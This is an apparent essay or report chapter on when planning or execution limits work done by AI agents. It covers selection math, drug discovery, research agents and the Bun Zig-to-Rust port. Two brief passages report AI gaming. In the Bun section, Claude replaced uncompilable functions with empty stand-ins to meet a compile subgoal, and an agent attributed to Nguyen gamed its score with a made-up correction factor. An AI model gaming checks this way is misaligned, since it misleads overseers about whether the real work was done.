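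Suppose news that makes the current subgoal useless arrives at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a day, each wasted day costs $c$, and the planner reviews the work every $R$ days at a cost of $k$ per review. News arrives on average halfway between two reviews, so the worker wastes about $R/2$ days each time. If such news is rare compared with reviews, the total cost per day is about

$$\frac{\lambda cR}{2}+\frac{k}{R},$$

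which is lowest when $R=\sqrt{2k/(\lambda c)}$. With such news once every 50 working days, \$400 lost for each wasted day and \$100 for a review, the best interval is five days, and the total cost is \$40 a day. Reviewing every day would cost \$104 a day, and reviewing every ten days \$50. If an AI worker does ten times as much work per day and runs into ten times as much news, the best interval falls to about a day and a half. A human planner who hands execution to a fast worker therefore has to look at the project more often, though the loss for each unit of work is smaller.

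Experiments with agents have found such a middle ground, at least in some settings. Paglieri and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like search task, and an intermediate frequency worked best in both. They think planning too often makes the agent's behavior unstable, in addition to using more computation. An agent that keeps making new plans may turn back halfway, or switch between subgoals without finishing any.

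They also trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning to decide when to plan. After this training, the agent could follow plans written by humans, and with their help it completed the game by collecting diamonds, which it had not managed alone. Agents trained only by imitating examples did not benefit from human plans. So human planning improved the best result an agent could reach here, but only if the agent had enough practice at carrying out plans.

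*PilotRL* (2025) contains contrary evidence. In BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, an agent that updated its plan every five steps had a success rate about 15% lower than one that updated it at every step, and took longer routes. The researchers blamed outdated plans. But they had trained the agent with a new plan at every step, so its worse results may instead come from having had little practice at following an old one.

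The best-known default for AI agents is to choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with making a full plan first and replanning only when needed. On about 3,000 questions that an agent could answer by searching databases or Wikipedia, full plans matched step-by-step planning in accuracy and used a half to a third as much text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, cites this result. One question was whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The full plan has four steps: look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent company and compare the two numbers.

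A full-plan agent wrote all the steps at the start and made a new plan only if a step failed, for example by returning no result. With GPT-5-mini on one set of database questions, full plans gave the right answer 90.1% of the time and step-by-step planning 91.2%, but the step-by-step agent read 4.6 times as much text. The gap in accuracy was larger in some other tests. Qwen3 scored 61.5% step by step on the Wikipedia questions and 51.7% with full plans, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.7% step by step on one database set and 74.9% with full plans.

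Gemini struggled because it often repeated a failed search word for word. On that database set, it made at least one repeated call in 35.8% of questions when it worked step by step, and in none with full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan makes a model more likely to change its approach, whereas choosing one step makes it more likely to try the same thing again. They also point out that many earlier studies that found full plans brittle gave the agents no chance to replan.

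This finding does not mean that planners can safely stop watching. In these tasks, the question already contained most of what the agent needed to plan, the data did not change, and the agent could tell immediately when a search failed. The kind of trap that Wang and colleagues built produces no error message, so a full-plan agent that replans only after a failure would fall into it and continue. Otani and colleagues limit their claim to well-defined tasks and expect step-by-step planning to keep its advantage when an agent has to explore. Chen and colleagues add that the experiment did not test whether full plans work better in predictable surroundings than in unpredictable ones.

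An agent can also replan when something contradicts its expectations, even if nothing has failed. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned only when the partner's behaviour surprised it. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. With three other triggers, including a fixed ten-step interval and a separate language model's judgement, it replanned between 43 and 169 times per episode and earned between 1,480 and 1,510.

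A busy person would tolerate about two interruptions at most, and certainly not 169, so human planners have even more reason to want a selective trigger. They can write one into the subgoal by telling the worker to stop and report if a stated assumption turns out false. The manager with the old database could have asked for a message if more than 1% of the records appeared twice. But the manager would have needed to suspect duplicates beforehand, and a worker with no stake in anything beyond the copying has little reason to mention them unasked.

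## When many attempts can replace a good choice

When execution is cheap, a planner can try many options instead of predicting which is best. An online shop that cannot tell which of twenty checkout pages will sell the most can have an AI worker build all twenty, show each to a few thousand customers, and keep the best. This works because a page costs little to build, and sales figures arrive within days and reliably measure what the shop wants. A drug company with twenty promising molecules has to choose among them before running a large clinical trial, because such a trial takes years and costs too much to run twenty times.

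### What it is worth to pick the most promising option

Suppose a planner has $n$ options whose true values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Before trying any of them, the planner scores each one on how promising it looks. The *predictive validity* of these scores, $\rho$, is their correlation with the true values. It is 1 if the scores predict the true values perfectly and 0 if they are no better than random.

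Let $s$ be an option's score, measured in standard deviations above the average score. If scores and values follow a joint normal distribution, an option with score $s$ is worth $\rho\sigma s$ more than an average option, on average. The factor $\rho$ is there because part of any high score is luck. The planner picks the option with the highest score, and the expected value of that score is $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. So the expected gain over picking at random is

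$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\sigma\,m_n.$$

The table gives this gain in units of $\sigma$.

| Options | $m_n$ | Gain if $\rho=0.3$ | Gain if $\rho=0.5$ | Gain if $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.47 |

The gain rises in proportion to validity but very slowly with the number of options. With 100 options, raising validity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from 0.75 to 1.25 standard deviations. A planner whose validity stays at 0.3 would need about 40,000 options to gain as much.

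Trying an option also scores it, usually with much higher validity than judging it beforehand. Suppose a planner has 20 ideas and a validity of 0.3. Picking the most promising idea gains an average of 0.56 standard deviations over picking at random. If an AI worker instead tries five of the ideas, drawn at random, and the results correlate 0.9 with the ideas' true values, keeping the idea with the best result gains 1.05. Even three attempts gain 0.76. But a planner with a validity of 0.6 gains 1.12 without trying anything, so replacing a better judge takes more attempts.

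### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the options are independent, but an AI system asked for 100 ideas may produce 100 versions of the same one. If the values of any two options have a correlation of $r$, the planner can select only on the part that differs, and the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain, so at a validity of 0.5, 100 such options are worth about as much as six independent ones. Nguyen's agent made many attempts, but they were correlated because every version of its code had the same wrong architecture.

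The formula also depends on the normal distribution. If a few options are far better than a normal distribution would allow, many attempts are worth more than the formula predicts, because they are more likely to include one of those options. Scoring errors can be just as extreme, and then extra attempts do harm. Suppose the scores have a validity of 0.5, except that one option in a hundred gets a perfect score through a bug or cheating, despite being average. With 10 options, there is a 10% chance that such a fake is present and wins, and the expected gain falls from 0.77 to 0.70. With 100 options, the chance is 63% and the gain falls from 1.25 to 0.46. With 1,000 options, a fake almost always wins and the gain is practically zero.

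This is a serious risk with AI workers because they can produce many attempts and may try to game the score, as Nguyen's agent did with its made-up correction factor. Before ordering more attempts, a planner should check whether the best scores so far are real.

### Drug discovery

Drug companies have spent decades increasing the number of molecules they try. Through the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, and since the mid-1990s the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) proposed that a fall in predictive validity, or how well tests predict a drug's effects in patients, could explain this.

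In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate molecule has a result on an early test, such as how strongly it binds to a protein, and an eventual outcome in patients. The two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. A company develops the molecules whose test result exceeds one threshold, and a molecule succeeds if its outcome exceeds another. Companies that can test more molecules can set a stricter first threshold, such as accepting only the best in a thousand instead of the best in a hundred. Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of accepted molecules that would succeed.

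Over much of the range they examined, raising $\rho$ by 0.1 increased this share more than testing ten times as many molecules did. The selection formula, which instead measures the average value of the winner, gives a similar result. With 100 options, raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases that average as much as keeping validity at 0.4 and expanding to about 700 options. Scannell and Bosley also found that when validity was very low, testing thousands of times as many molecules hardly helped.

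Adding more tests was a poor replacement for one good test. In one comparison, each test accepted the top tenth of molecules, and a tenth of all molecules were good enough to succeed. A company using a single test of validity 0.9 had to screen 14 molecules for each success. With two tests of validity 0.7 it had to screen 33, and with three of validity 0.6 it had to screen 70. The single test also left a higher share of successes among the accepted molecules. A second test could even lower that share if it agreed closely with the first but poorly with the outcome in patients. A planner who asks several AI models to rate the same plans faces the same risk, because their ratings may agree for reasons unrelated to whether a plan will work.

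Scannell and Bosley suspect that good tests fall out of use because they lead to cures, and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests. Managers may also prefer fast but poor tests, because they can count molecules screened but can only guess at validity. Together, these effects could have lowered average validity enough to cancel the gains in speed.

The model shows that a modest fall in validity would be enough to explain the rising costs, but it does not show that validity fell. Scannell and Bosley did not measure validity over time, which they say is hard because companies cannot give thousands of molecules to patients to find out how well an early test ranked them. When they repeated the analysis with distributions other than the normal, they often, but not always, got similar results. They advise scientists to trust their own judgement of which tests are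 valid, even if this means screening a tenth as many molecules.

The drug company AstraZeneca tried something like this. Between 2005 and 2010 it brought more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), but they failed at a higher rate. The company reviewed its projects from those years in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) and listed five things to get right: the target in the body, the tissue, the safety, the patients and the commercial potential. It had begun to revise its research strategy in 2011 and later reported that the share of candidate drugs that made it through the last phase of clinical trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

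That nearly fivefold improvement fits the idea that making better choices matters more than making more attempts. But *Six decades of evidence*, a reply in a debate about animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca changed its choice of targets, dosing models, patient selection and safety tests at the same time, so comparing the company before and after the reorganisation cannot show how much each change contributed. The earlier review had attributed more than half of the terminated projects to safety problems, so choosing better targets was probably only part of the improvement. AstraZeneca also started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. BioCentury adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, where choosing well may be easier than in new areas of biology.

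### AI agents that rank experiments before running them

AI research agents now face the drug companies' problem over a few hours rather than decades. They can write machine-learning experiments in minutes, but running one may occupy an expensive processor for hours or days. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) examined whether an agent does better if it ranks its ideas before testing them.

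Foster and colleagues tested their agent on 20 tasks with text or tables, such as answering arithmetic word problems. The agent had 24 hours on one processor for each task, and they repeated every run ten times. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and ran one. In the baseline version, it chose at random. In the second version, a language model read the candidates' code and the results of earlier experiments, then compared the candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament. In the third version, the model could also run pilot experiments, with a time limit of about five minutes, before deciding. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the candidates, so a stronger judge cannot explain the results. For comparison, Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the one with the best validation score. They counted only that candidate's running time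 toward the 24 hours, although a real agent would have to spend time running all 15.

On a scale where 1 is the best published result and 0 the worst agent's, the average scores were as follows.

| How the agent picked one of 15 candidates | Score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading them | 0.711 |
| With pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 | 0.748 |

Reading the candidates gave an agent about 40% of what it could gain by running all of them, and adding pilot experiments raised that to about 70%. Both methods reached the baseline's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. The pilot experiments used processor time, so the version that included them fell behind at first and overtook the others later.

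In a separate test, Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs and had models predict which of each pair would lead to the better final result. GPT-5 was right 65% of the time from reading alone. With pilot experiments it was right 79% of the time when they could take five minutes, 83% with half an hour and 84% with four hours. If scores and values are normal, a judge with validity $\rho$ ranks a random pair correctly with probability

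$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

so these accuracies correspond to validities of about 0.44 for reading, 0.78 for a five-minute pilot and 0.88 for a four-hour one. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers left out pairs that were nearly tied. Even so, a few minutes of trying improved the judgement far more than the next few hours did.

The improvement in the full runs was small. A random run with either method beat a random baseline run on the same task about 59% of the time. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were barely above chance, at 50.7% for reading and 50.2% for pilots. The researchers used only one model and one set of tasks. They also did not count the time the judge spent reading, but for the version without pilots this was only about 40 minutes per run, and subtracting it lowers that version's score from 0.711 to 0.708.

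### AI agents that decide where to try again

An agent that has tried several ideas must decide whether to improve the best one or start on another. In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an agent that bases this decision on how much of its budget remains. One part of the system writes research plans and arranges them in a tree, where each branch develops an idea in a different direction. Another part writes the code for a plan, runs the experiments and reports the result. Both parts share one budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

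At each fork in the tree, the agent picks a branch at random, with probability proportional to $Q^{\alpha}$. $Q$ is the branch's average score so far, and $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the share of the budget that remains, up to a maximum of 10. If one branch averages 0.8 and another 0.4, the odds of picking the better one are 2 to 1 at the start, when $\alpha$ is 1. They rise to 4 to 1 with half the budget left and 1,024 to 1 with a tenth left. Trying a doubtful branch early can help later if it turns out well, but near the end too little budget remains to use what the agent learns.

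Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simple loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that repeatedly changes one experiment and keeps the changes that help. Both used GPT-5 with 1.5 million tokens per task. On 12 tasks that involved rediscovering published findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average with 13.3 attempts, and AutoResearch scored 0.702 with 27. PrimeScientist did better on six tasks, equally well on two and worse on four. Much of its lead came from one task, and without that task the averages were 0.753 and 0.727. On eight programming tasks, its lead again depended on one task, and the two agents scored practically the same on the other seven.

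The savings in attempts are more convincing than the higher scores. PrimeScientist needed fewer attempts on 23 of the 24 tasks. Yu and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, but they repeated six programming tasks three times with a smaller model. The average scores were then almost identical, 0.4363 and 0.4359, while PrimeScientist made 21.6 attempts per task and the other agent made 28.4. Both agents had the same token budget, so PrimeScientist replaced attempts with planning and did not save tokens. Fewer attempts save money when each one also uses expensive processors or materials, but Yu and colleagues did not match the two agents on processor time.

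They also kept the rest of PrimeScientist the same and changed only the rule for picking a branch. On eight tasks, their rule scored 0.598, always taking the best branch scored 0.563, and picking at random scored 0.546. Random picking scored higher than their rule on two of the eight tasks. With one run per rule on each task, these differences could easily be luck.

In the tasks about published findings, the score that guided both agents measured how well their conclusions matched the known answer. Researchers looking for something new have no such score and must judge from the experiment itself whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake, so their attempts have lower validity than those in this test.

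### When to try and when to choose

A planner can decide how many options to try by comparing the cost of one more attempt with what it should add. After $k$ attempts, another is worthwhile if

$$\rho\,\sigma\,(m_{k+1}-m_k)>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $\rho$ now stands for how well the measured results correlate with true values. The difference $m_{k+1}-m_k$ is 0.56 for the second attempt, 0.28 for the third and only 0.05 for the tenth.

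Suppose the yearly profits from different checkout pages have a standard deviation of \$10,000, a page costs \$50 to build and test, and the measured sales have a validity of 0.9. The shop should then try nearly 70 pages. If a page costs \$2,000 instead, the shop should try three. If a page costs \$50 but the test is so short that its validity is only 0.3, the shop should try about 25. If the pages differ in profit by only a few dollars, the shop should use the first one without testing or predicting. A wide spread of values also makes good judgement valuable, so the planner's choice matters most when values vary widely and attempts are expensive.

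The inequality leaves out the time that results take to arrive. This delay matters less if a worker can make all the attempts at once, since the planner then waits only once. But if each attempt builds on the result of the one before, ten attempts take 20 days when each result takes two days, and five years when each takes six months. The usual remedy is a faster substitute measure, such as a laboratory test in place of a clinical trial, but the substitute can be so much less valid that the extra attempts help little.

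Trying many options also works only if the planner can discard the failures. In the expected-loss formula for a wrong subgoal, the lasting damage $U$ applies to every failed attempt, and keeping the best result doesn't undo it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing such damage, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of causing it at least once. The shop can delete the 19 checkout pages it doesn't use, but a surgeon can't undo a failed operation before trying another on the same patient.

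## Software engineering

Programmers can usually undo a bad change, and they can often test one within minutes. By the reasoning so far, a poor subgoal should do less harm in software than in drug development or surgery. But mistakes take very different amounts of time to show, depending on whether the work is fixing a reported bug, choosing the structure of a program or deciding which program to build.

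### A port with the specification already written

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in a programming language called Zig. In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because code released memory too early, twice or never. Another language, Rust, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler catches many of the remaining mistakes.

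In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the new version passed every existing test after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and that the computing would have cost about \$165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used one of its models before release, so he had reasons to present the project favourably. Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping the port.

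Claude could settle nearly every question about how a function in the new program should behave by reading the old version, which was written in Zig. Bun's tests, which made more than a million separate checks, also worked for both versions because the Bun team had written them in a third language.

Sumner thought only two big questions remained, and called everything else "tactics". The first was whether to replace the code gradually or all at once. He chose all at once, because a gradual replacement needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. The second was how closely to follow the original. He chose a literal translation with the same architecture, so that his team would still recognise the code, and left the tidying for later.

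Working out how to do the translation still took skill. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the discussion up as a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and when a fault kept recurring, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

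One of these faults came from a badly defined subgoal. Sumner asked Claude to get all parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Like the robot in Dietterich's maze, it completed the subgoal without helping with the goal. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

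When Claude had translated all the files, none of the program worked. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which copies of Claude divided up and fixed. They then did the same with failing tests, reducing the number of test files with failures from 972 to 23 in two days. These stages required little planning because the errors and failing tests served as subgoals.

The specification had gaps. Sumner's team later found 19 faults that the port introduced, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, whereas Rust leaves the whole check out of the version that users receive. One such check also updated a list that another feature needed, so the feature broke for users but worked for developers.

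Once Sumner had decided on a literal port, the work was almost entirely execution-bound. A better planner might have avoided the false starts and saved a few days, but a much weaker worker would probably not have finished. The decision to port Bun at all is harder to classify. Sumner had rejected a rewrite by hand because it would have stopped all other work for a year, and his team had begun to adopt stricter conventions for writing Zig instead. Having a better worker available therefore changed which plan was best. By the time Sumner wrote his account, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs. In a test that built the same small project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB.

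### How much better direction helps

Most people who use coding agents have no finished program to copy. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript, listed the important decisions, labelled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. It attributed 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions to people. Execution included choices like which files to change, which commands to run and which programming language to use, although the choice of language was the main decision in the Bun project.

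These shares show who made the decisions but not which decisions limited the results. Comparing more and less expert users is more informative. The model rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a Python script had to enforce would count as an expert. The rating therefore comes close to measuring planning skill.

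A session counted as a *verified success* if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. The table shows the results after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software. "Trouble" means clear signs of failure during the session, such as errors or repeated attempts.

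| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Going from novice to intermediate raised verified success by at least 13 percentage points, but going from intermediate to expert raised it by at most five. This suggests that a planner mainly needs to understand the problem well enough to give usable directions and recognise a wrong result. Replacing a novice who is directing Claude with a competent person may double the rate of verified success, while replacing a competent person with an expert would raise it by less than a fifth. If a competent person is already directing Claude, a better model might well raise the rate more than an expert would.

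The gains from better direction may level off because the sessions are short. A typical session has about four exchanges, so even a mediocre planner soon sees what Claude has done and can correct the next instruction. Experts may also attempt harder tasks than the adjustments account for, since Anthropic estimated each task's value only roughly, from the prices of similar freelance jobs.

The definition of success matters even more, because a session counts as successful if the person achieved what they set out to do, even if they built a feature that nobody will use. The study therefore measures how much expertise helps people direct Claude toward a goal they have already chosen, and the flattening is not evidence about the returns to choosing better goals.

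Knowing how to program made little difference to success. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, and the two groups had nearly equal rates of partial success. This makes sense if Claude supplies most of the programming skill and the person supplies the knowledge of the problem.

All of these results depend on a model's reading of the transcripts, and Anthropic could not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. It also did not assign expertise at random. The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, so a session's success may affect the expertise rating. When a session goes badly, Claude has more reason to correct the person, which makes the person look less expert. The two groups also run into trouble on different problems; among sessions that hit trouble, those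 of the most expert users had about twice the estimated value of the novices'. The study excludes automated sessions, in which no person is present to correct a poor instruction.

### Workers that already have the plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models succeed when they are given a perfect plan. The researchers gave each model a dictionary in which every word had a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the named words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), any failure had to come from execution.

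Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of still having made no mistake by the fifteenth turn. Small error rates compound, as in the earlier example of a job with 20 subgoals. If a worker completes each step correctly with probability $p$ and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

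$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s$ at 50%, a worker that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can complete 138, and at 99.9% nearly 700. An improvement barely visible on a short task can therefore make a worker useful for tasks many times as long.

The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the earlier answers shown to the model. Accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the first even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong ones. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering did not repeat the pattern of their mistakes. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could execute in one go. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at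 four steps, whereas with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Adding numbers is much simpler than programming, but the experiment shows that failure on a long task isn't by itself evidence of bad planning. The formula fits software best where mistakes go unnoticed. In the Bun port, the first complete translation contained thousands of mistakes, which Claude could correct because the compiler and the tests revealed them. The compiler and the tests had missed the 19 faults that got through.

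*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested agents on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported faults in open-source software. An agent wrote a plan, then worked one action at a time with the plan in view. Depending on the model, it completed the planned steps in order in only 12% to 25% of runs. The researchers also tested a hierarchical agent, in which one copy of the model divides the task into subgoals, hands them to other copies and combines the results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

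| Model | No written plan | Plan in view | Hierarchical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 |

Writing a plan down helped only one of the three models, but a program that enforced the plan's structure helped all three. The researchers conclude that most of the gain comes from better execution. That conclusion is only partly convincing, because the copy that divides the task and assigns subgoals is also planning.

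Choosing the best of four kinds of plan for each problem, with hindsight, solved 55% of the problems with DeepSeek, compared with 44% for the hierarchical agent alone. But retrying the best single kind three times came within about three percentage points of that 55%, so more attempts could almost entirely replace a better choice of plan here.

On a separate set of simulated household tasks, a language model rated the plans from 0 to 3. The ratings hardly predicted which tasks the agent would complete, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18, perhaps partly because most plans scored close to 3 and the ratings varied little. Still, choosing between plans by these ratings would have worked little better than choosing at random.

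### Studies of where agents go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning and memory errors dominate as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on progressively longer tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels closely matched a human expert's on 40 failures.

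None of the seven categories covers a good plan that the agent carried out badly. "Planning error" includes choosing the wrong next action. In one example, an agent asked to find the answer with the most votes left the page sorted by date and cited a recent comment with few votes. The person who asked would probably call this bad execution. Categories this broad make a large share of planning errors less surprising.

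Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a more even split in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on questions that required research. Claude read the whole transcript of each run and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. The fault arose during the choice of a plan or action in 24 runs and during the execution of an operation in 34. In 13 others it arose before that, while the goal, limits and permissions were being set, and in the other 24 it arose in later stages such as interpreting or checking results.

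But the same study also reports that in 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy, so an agent returned to an earlier saved state would have repeated the mistake. Planning therefore accounts for 24, 37 or 56 of the 95 failures, depending on what counts as planning. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these Claude placed the origin earlier than they had. Claude was highly confident in only 38 of its judgements.

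Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task, so they could find only execution errors. The two studies of failed runs let agents plan for themselves and found many errors in those plans. The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Apart from a few runs in the second study of failed runs, none of these results come from software projects.

Nearly all of this planning took place inside a task that someone else had set. If a person asks for the top-voted answer and the agent plans its search badly, a better agent would fix the problem given the same request. The errors would become the human's responsibility only if the human specified every click. Someone who gives an AI worker smaller subgoals, perhaps so that it doesn't have to plan far ahead, takes over planning decisions that a capable agent might have made better.

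A human planner could still help by reading the agent's output. In 72% of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the transcript contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

### Much more code, slightly more released software

Success on individual tasks does not necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the later year might have been using it privately.

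The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, a *pull request* is a request to merge changes into a project, and a *release* is a numbered version for users.

| Measure | Activity relative to before |
|---|---|
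| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This is the pattern that Amdahl's law would lead one to expect when one part of the work speeds up and the rest does not. Demirer and colleagues explain it with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, mostly human. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more code is a very poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and integrating it. If a stage receives unlimited input from the one before and nothing else changes, its output grows by a factor of at most

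$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\theta$ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when its input rises by 1%. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\theta=0.5$, the limit is 1.26. Even an infinite supply of code would then increase the next stage's output by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues chose the value of 0.25 to fit the pattern in their data, so it describes the slowdown but doesn't prove what causes it. Human review is a plausible cause, since someone has to check an agent's changes before merging them. Reviewing code is part of carrying out a plan, so if review holds back releases, the remedy is faster or more reliable checking rather than a better choice of what to build.

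Some of the gap may come from the measures themselves. Agents can write long-winded code, so seventeen times as many lines do not contain seventeen times as much useful work. A team may also put twice as many features in each release while still publishing one a month. The figures for releases cover far fewer developers, because Demirer and colleagues could include only people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool. For one of the agents, that meant about 7,300 people, compared with 57,400 for commits. All of the data on developers' output come from public projects, some of which may never have been meant for release.

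Poor choices about what to build could also contribute. When code takes little effort to write, developers may start projects they would previously have dismissed, then abandon them before release. The GitHub data can't show how often this happens, because an abandoned bad idea looks the same as a good idea waiting for review.

App store data come closer to testing the choice of product. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, rose mildly on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

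This may have happened because AI tools helped people build apps that few others wanted, because the apps were badly made, or because good apps were hard to notice among so many others. Demirer and colleagues could not tell low quality from slow discovery, and they measured use only through downloads or the number of ratings. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the customer may be easier to consult.

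### Routine tasks, architecture and product choice

The evidence that execution is the limit is strongest for routine tasks. When a program already exists and a test shows what is wrong with it, a competent person can state the subgoal in a sentence, and a better agent will complete it more often. Better planning skills would help the person little. If the agent misunderstands the request, the test fails and the person can try again.

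Architecture is harder to judge early because a poor structure can pass its first tests and cause trouble only when the program has to do something new. In Nguyen's project, even failing tests did not show that the structure was to blame. Sumner avoided most architectural decisions by keeping the old architecture. He departed from it once, splitting the program into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster. He had not prepared enough for this change. Many parts depended on one another in circles, so he had to add one round of work to decide where the tangled code should go and another to move it.

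The Bun project also suggests that better workers can make bad architectural choices less damaging. Sumner wrote that, until very recently, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. If a rewrite takes days instead of a year, choosing the wrong language does much less lasting harm. This applies only to software with tests as thorough as Bun's, and it probably applies less to decisions that outsiders rely on, such as the format in which customers store their data.

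An existing test suite doesn't help with choosing what to build, since it can show that a feature works but not that anyone needs it. Demirer and colleagues note that their model could treat the idea for a feature as another stage, where AI tools propose candidates and people select among them. An agent can then produce more proposals, which helps a company that can quickly try them on many customers, like the online shop with its checkout pages. But a developer with a new app and no audience gets so few responses that even a good idea may look like a failure.

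## Research: what a good choice of experiments is worth

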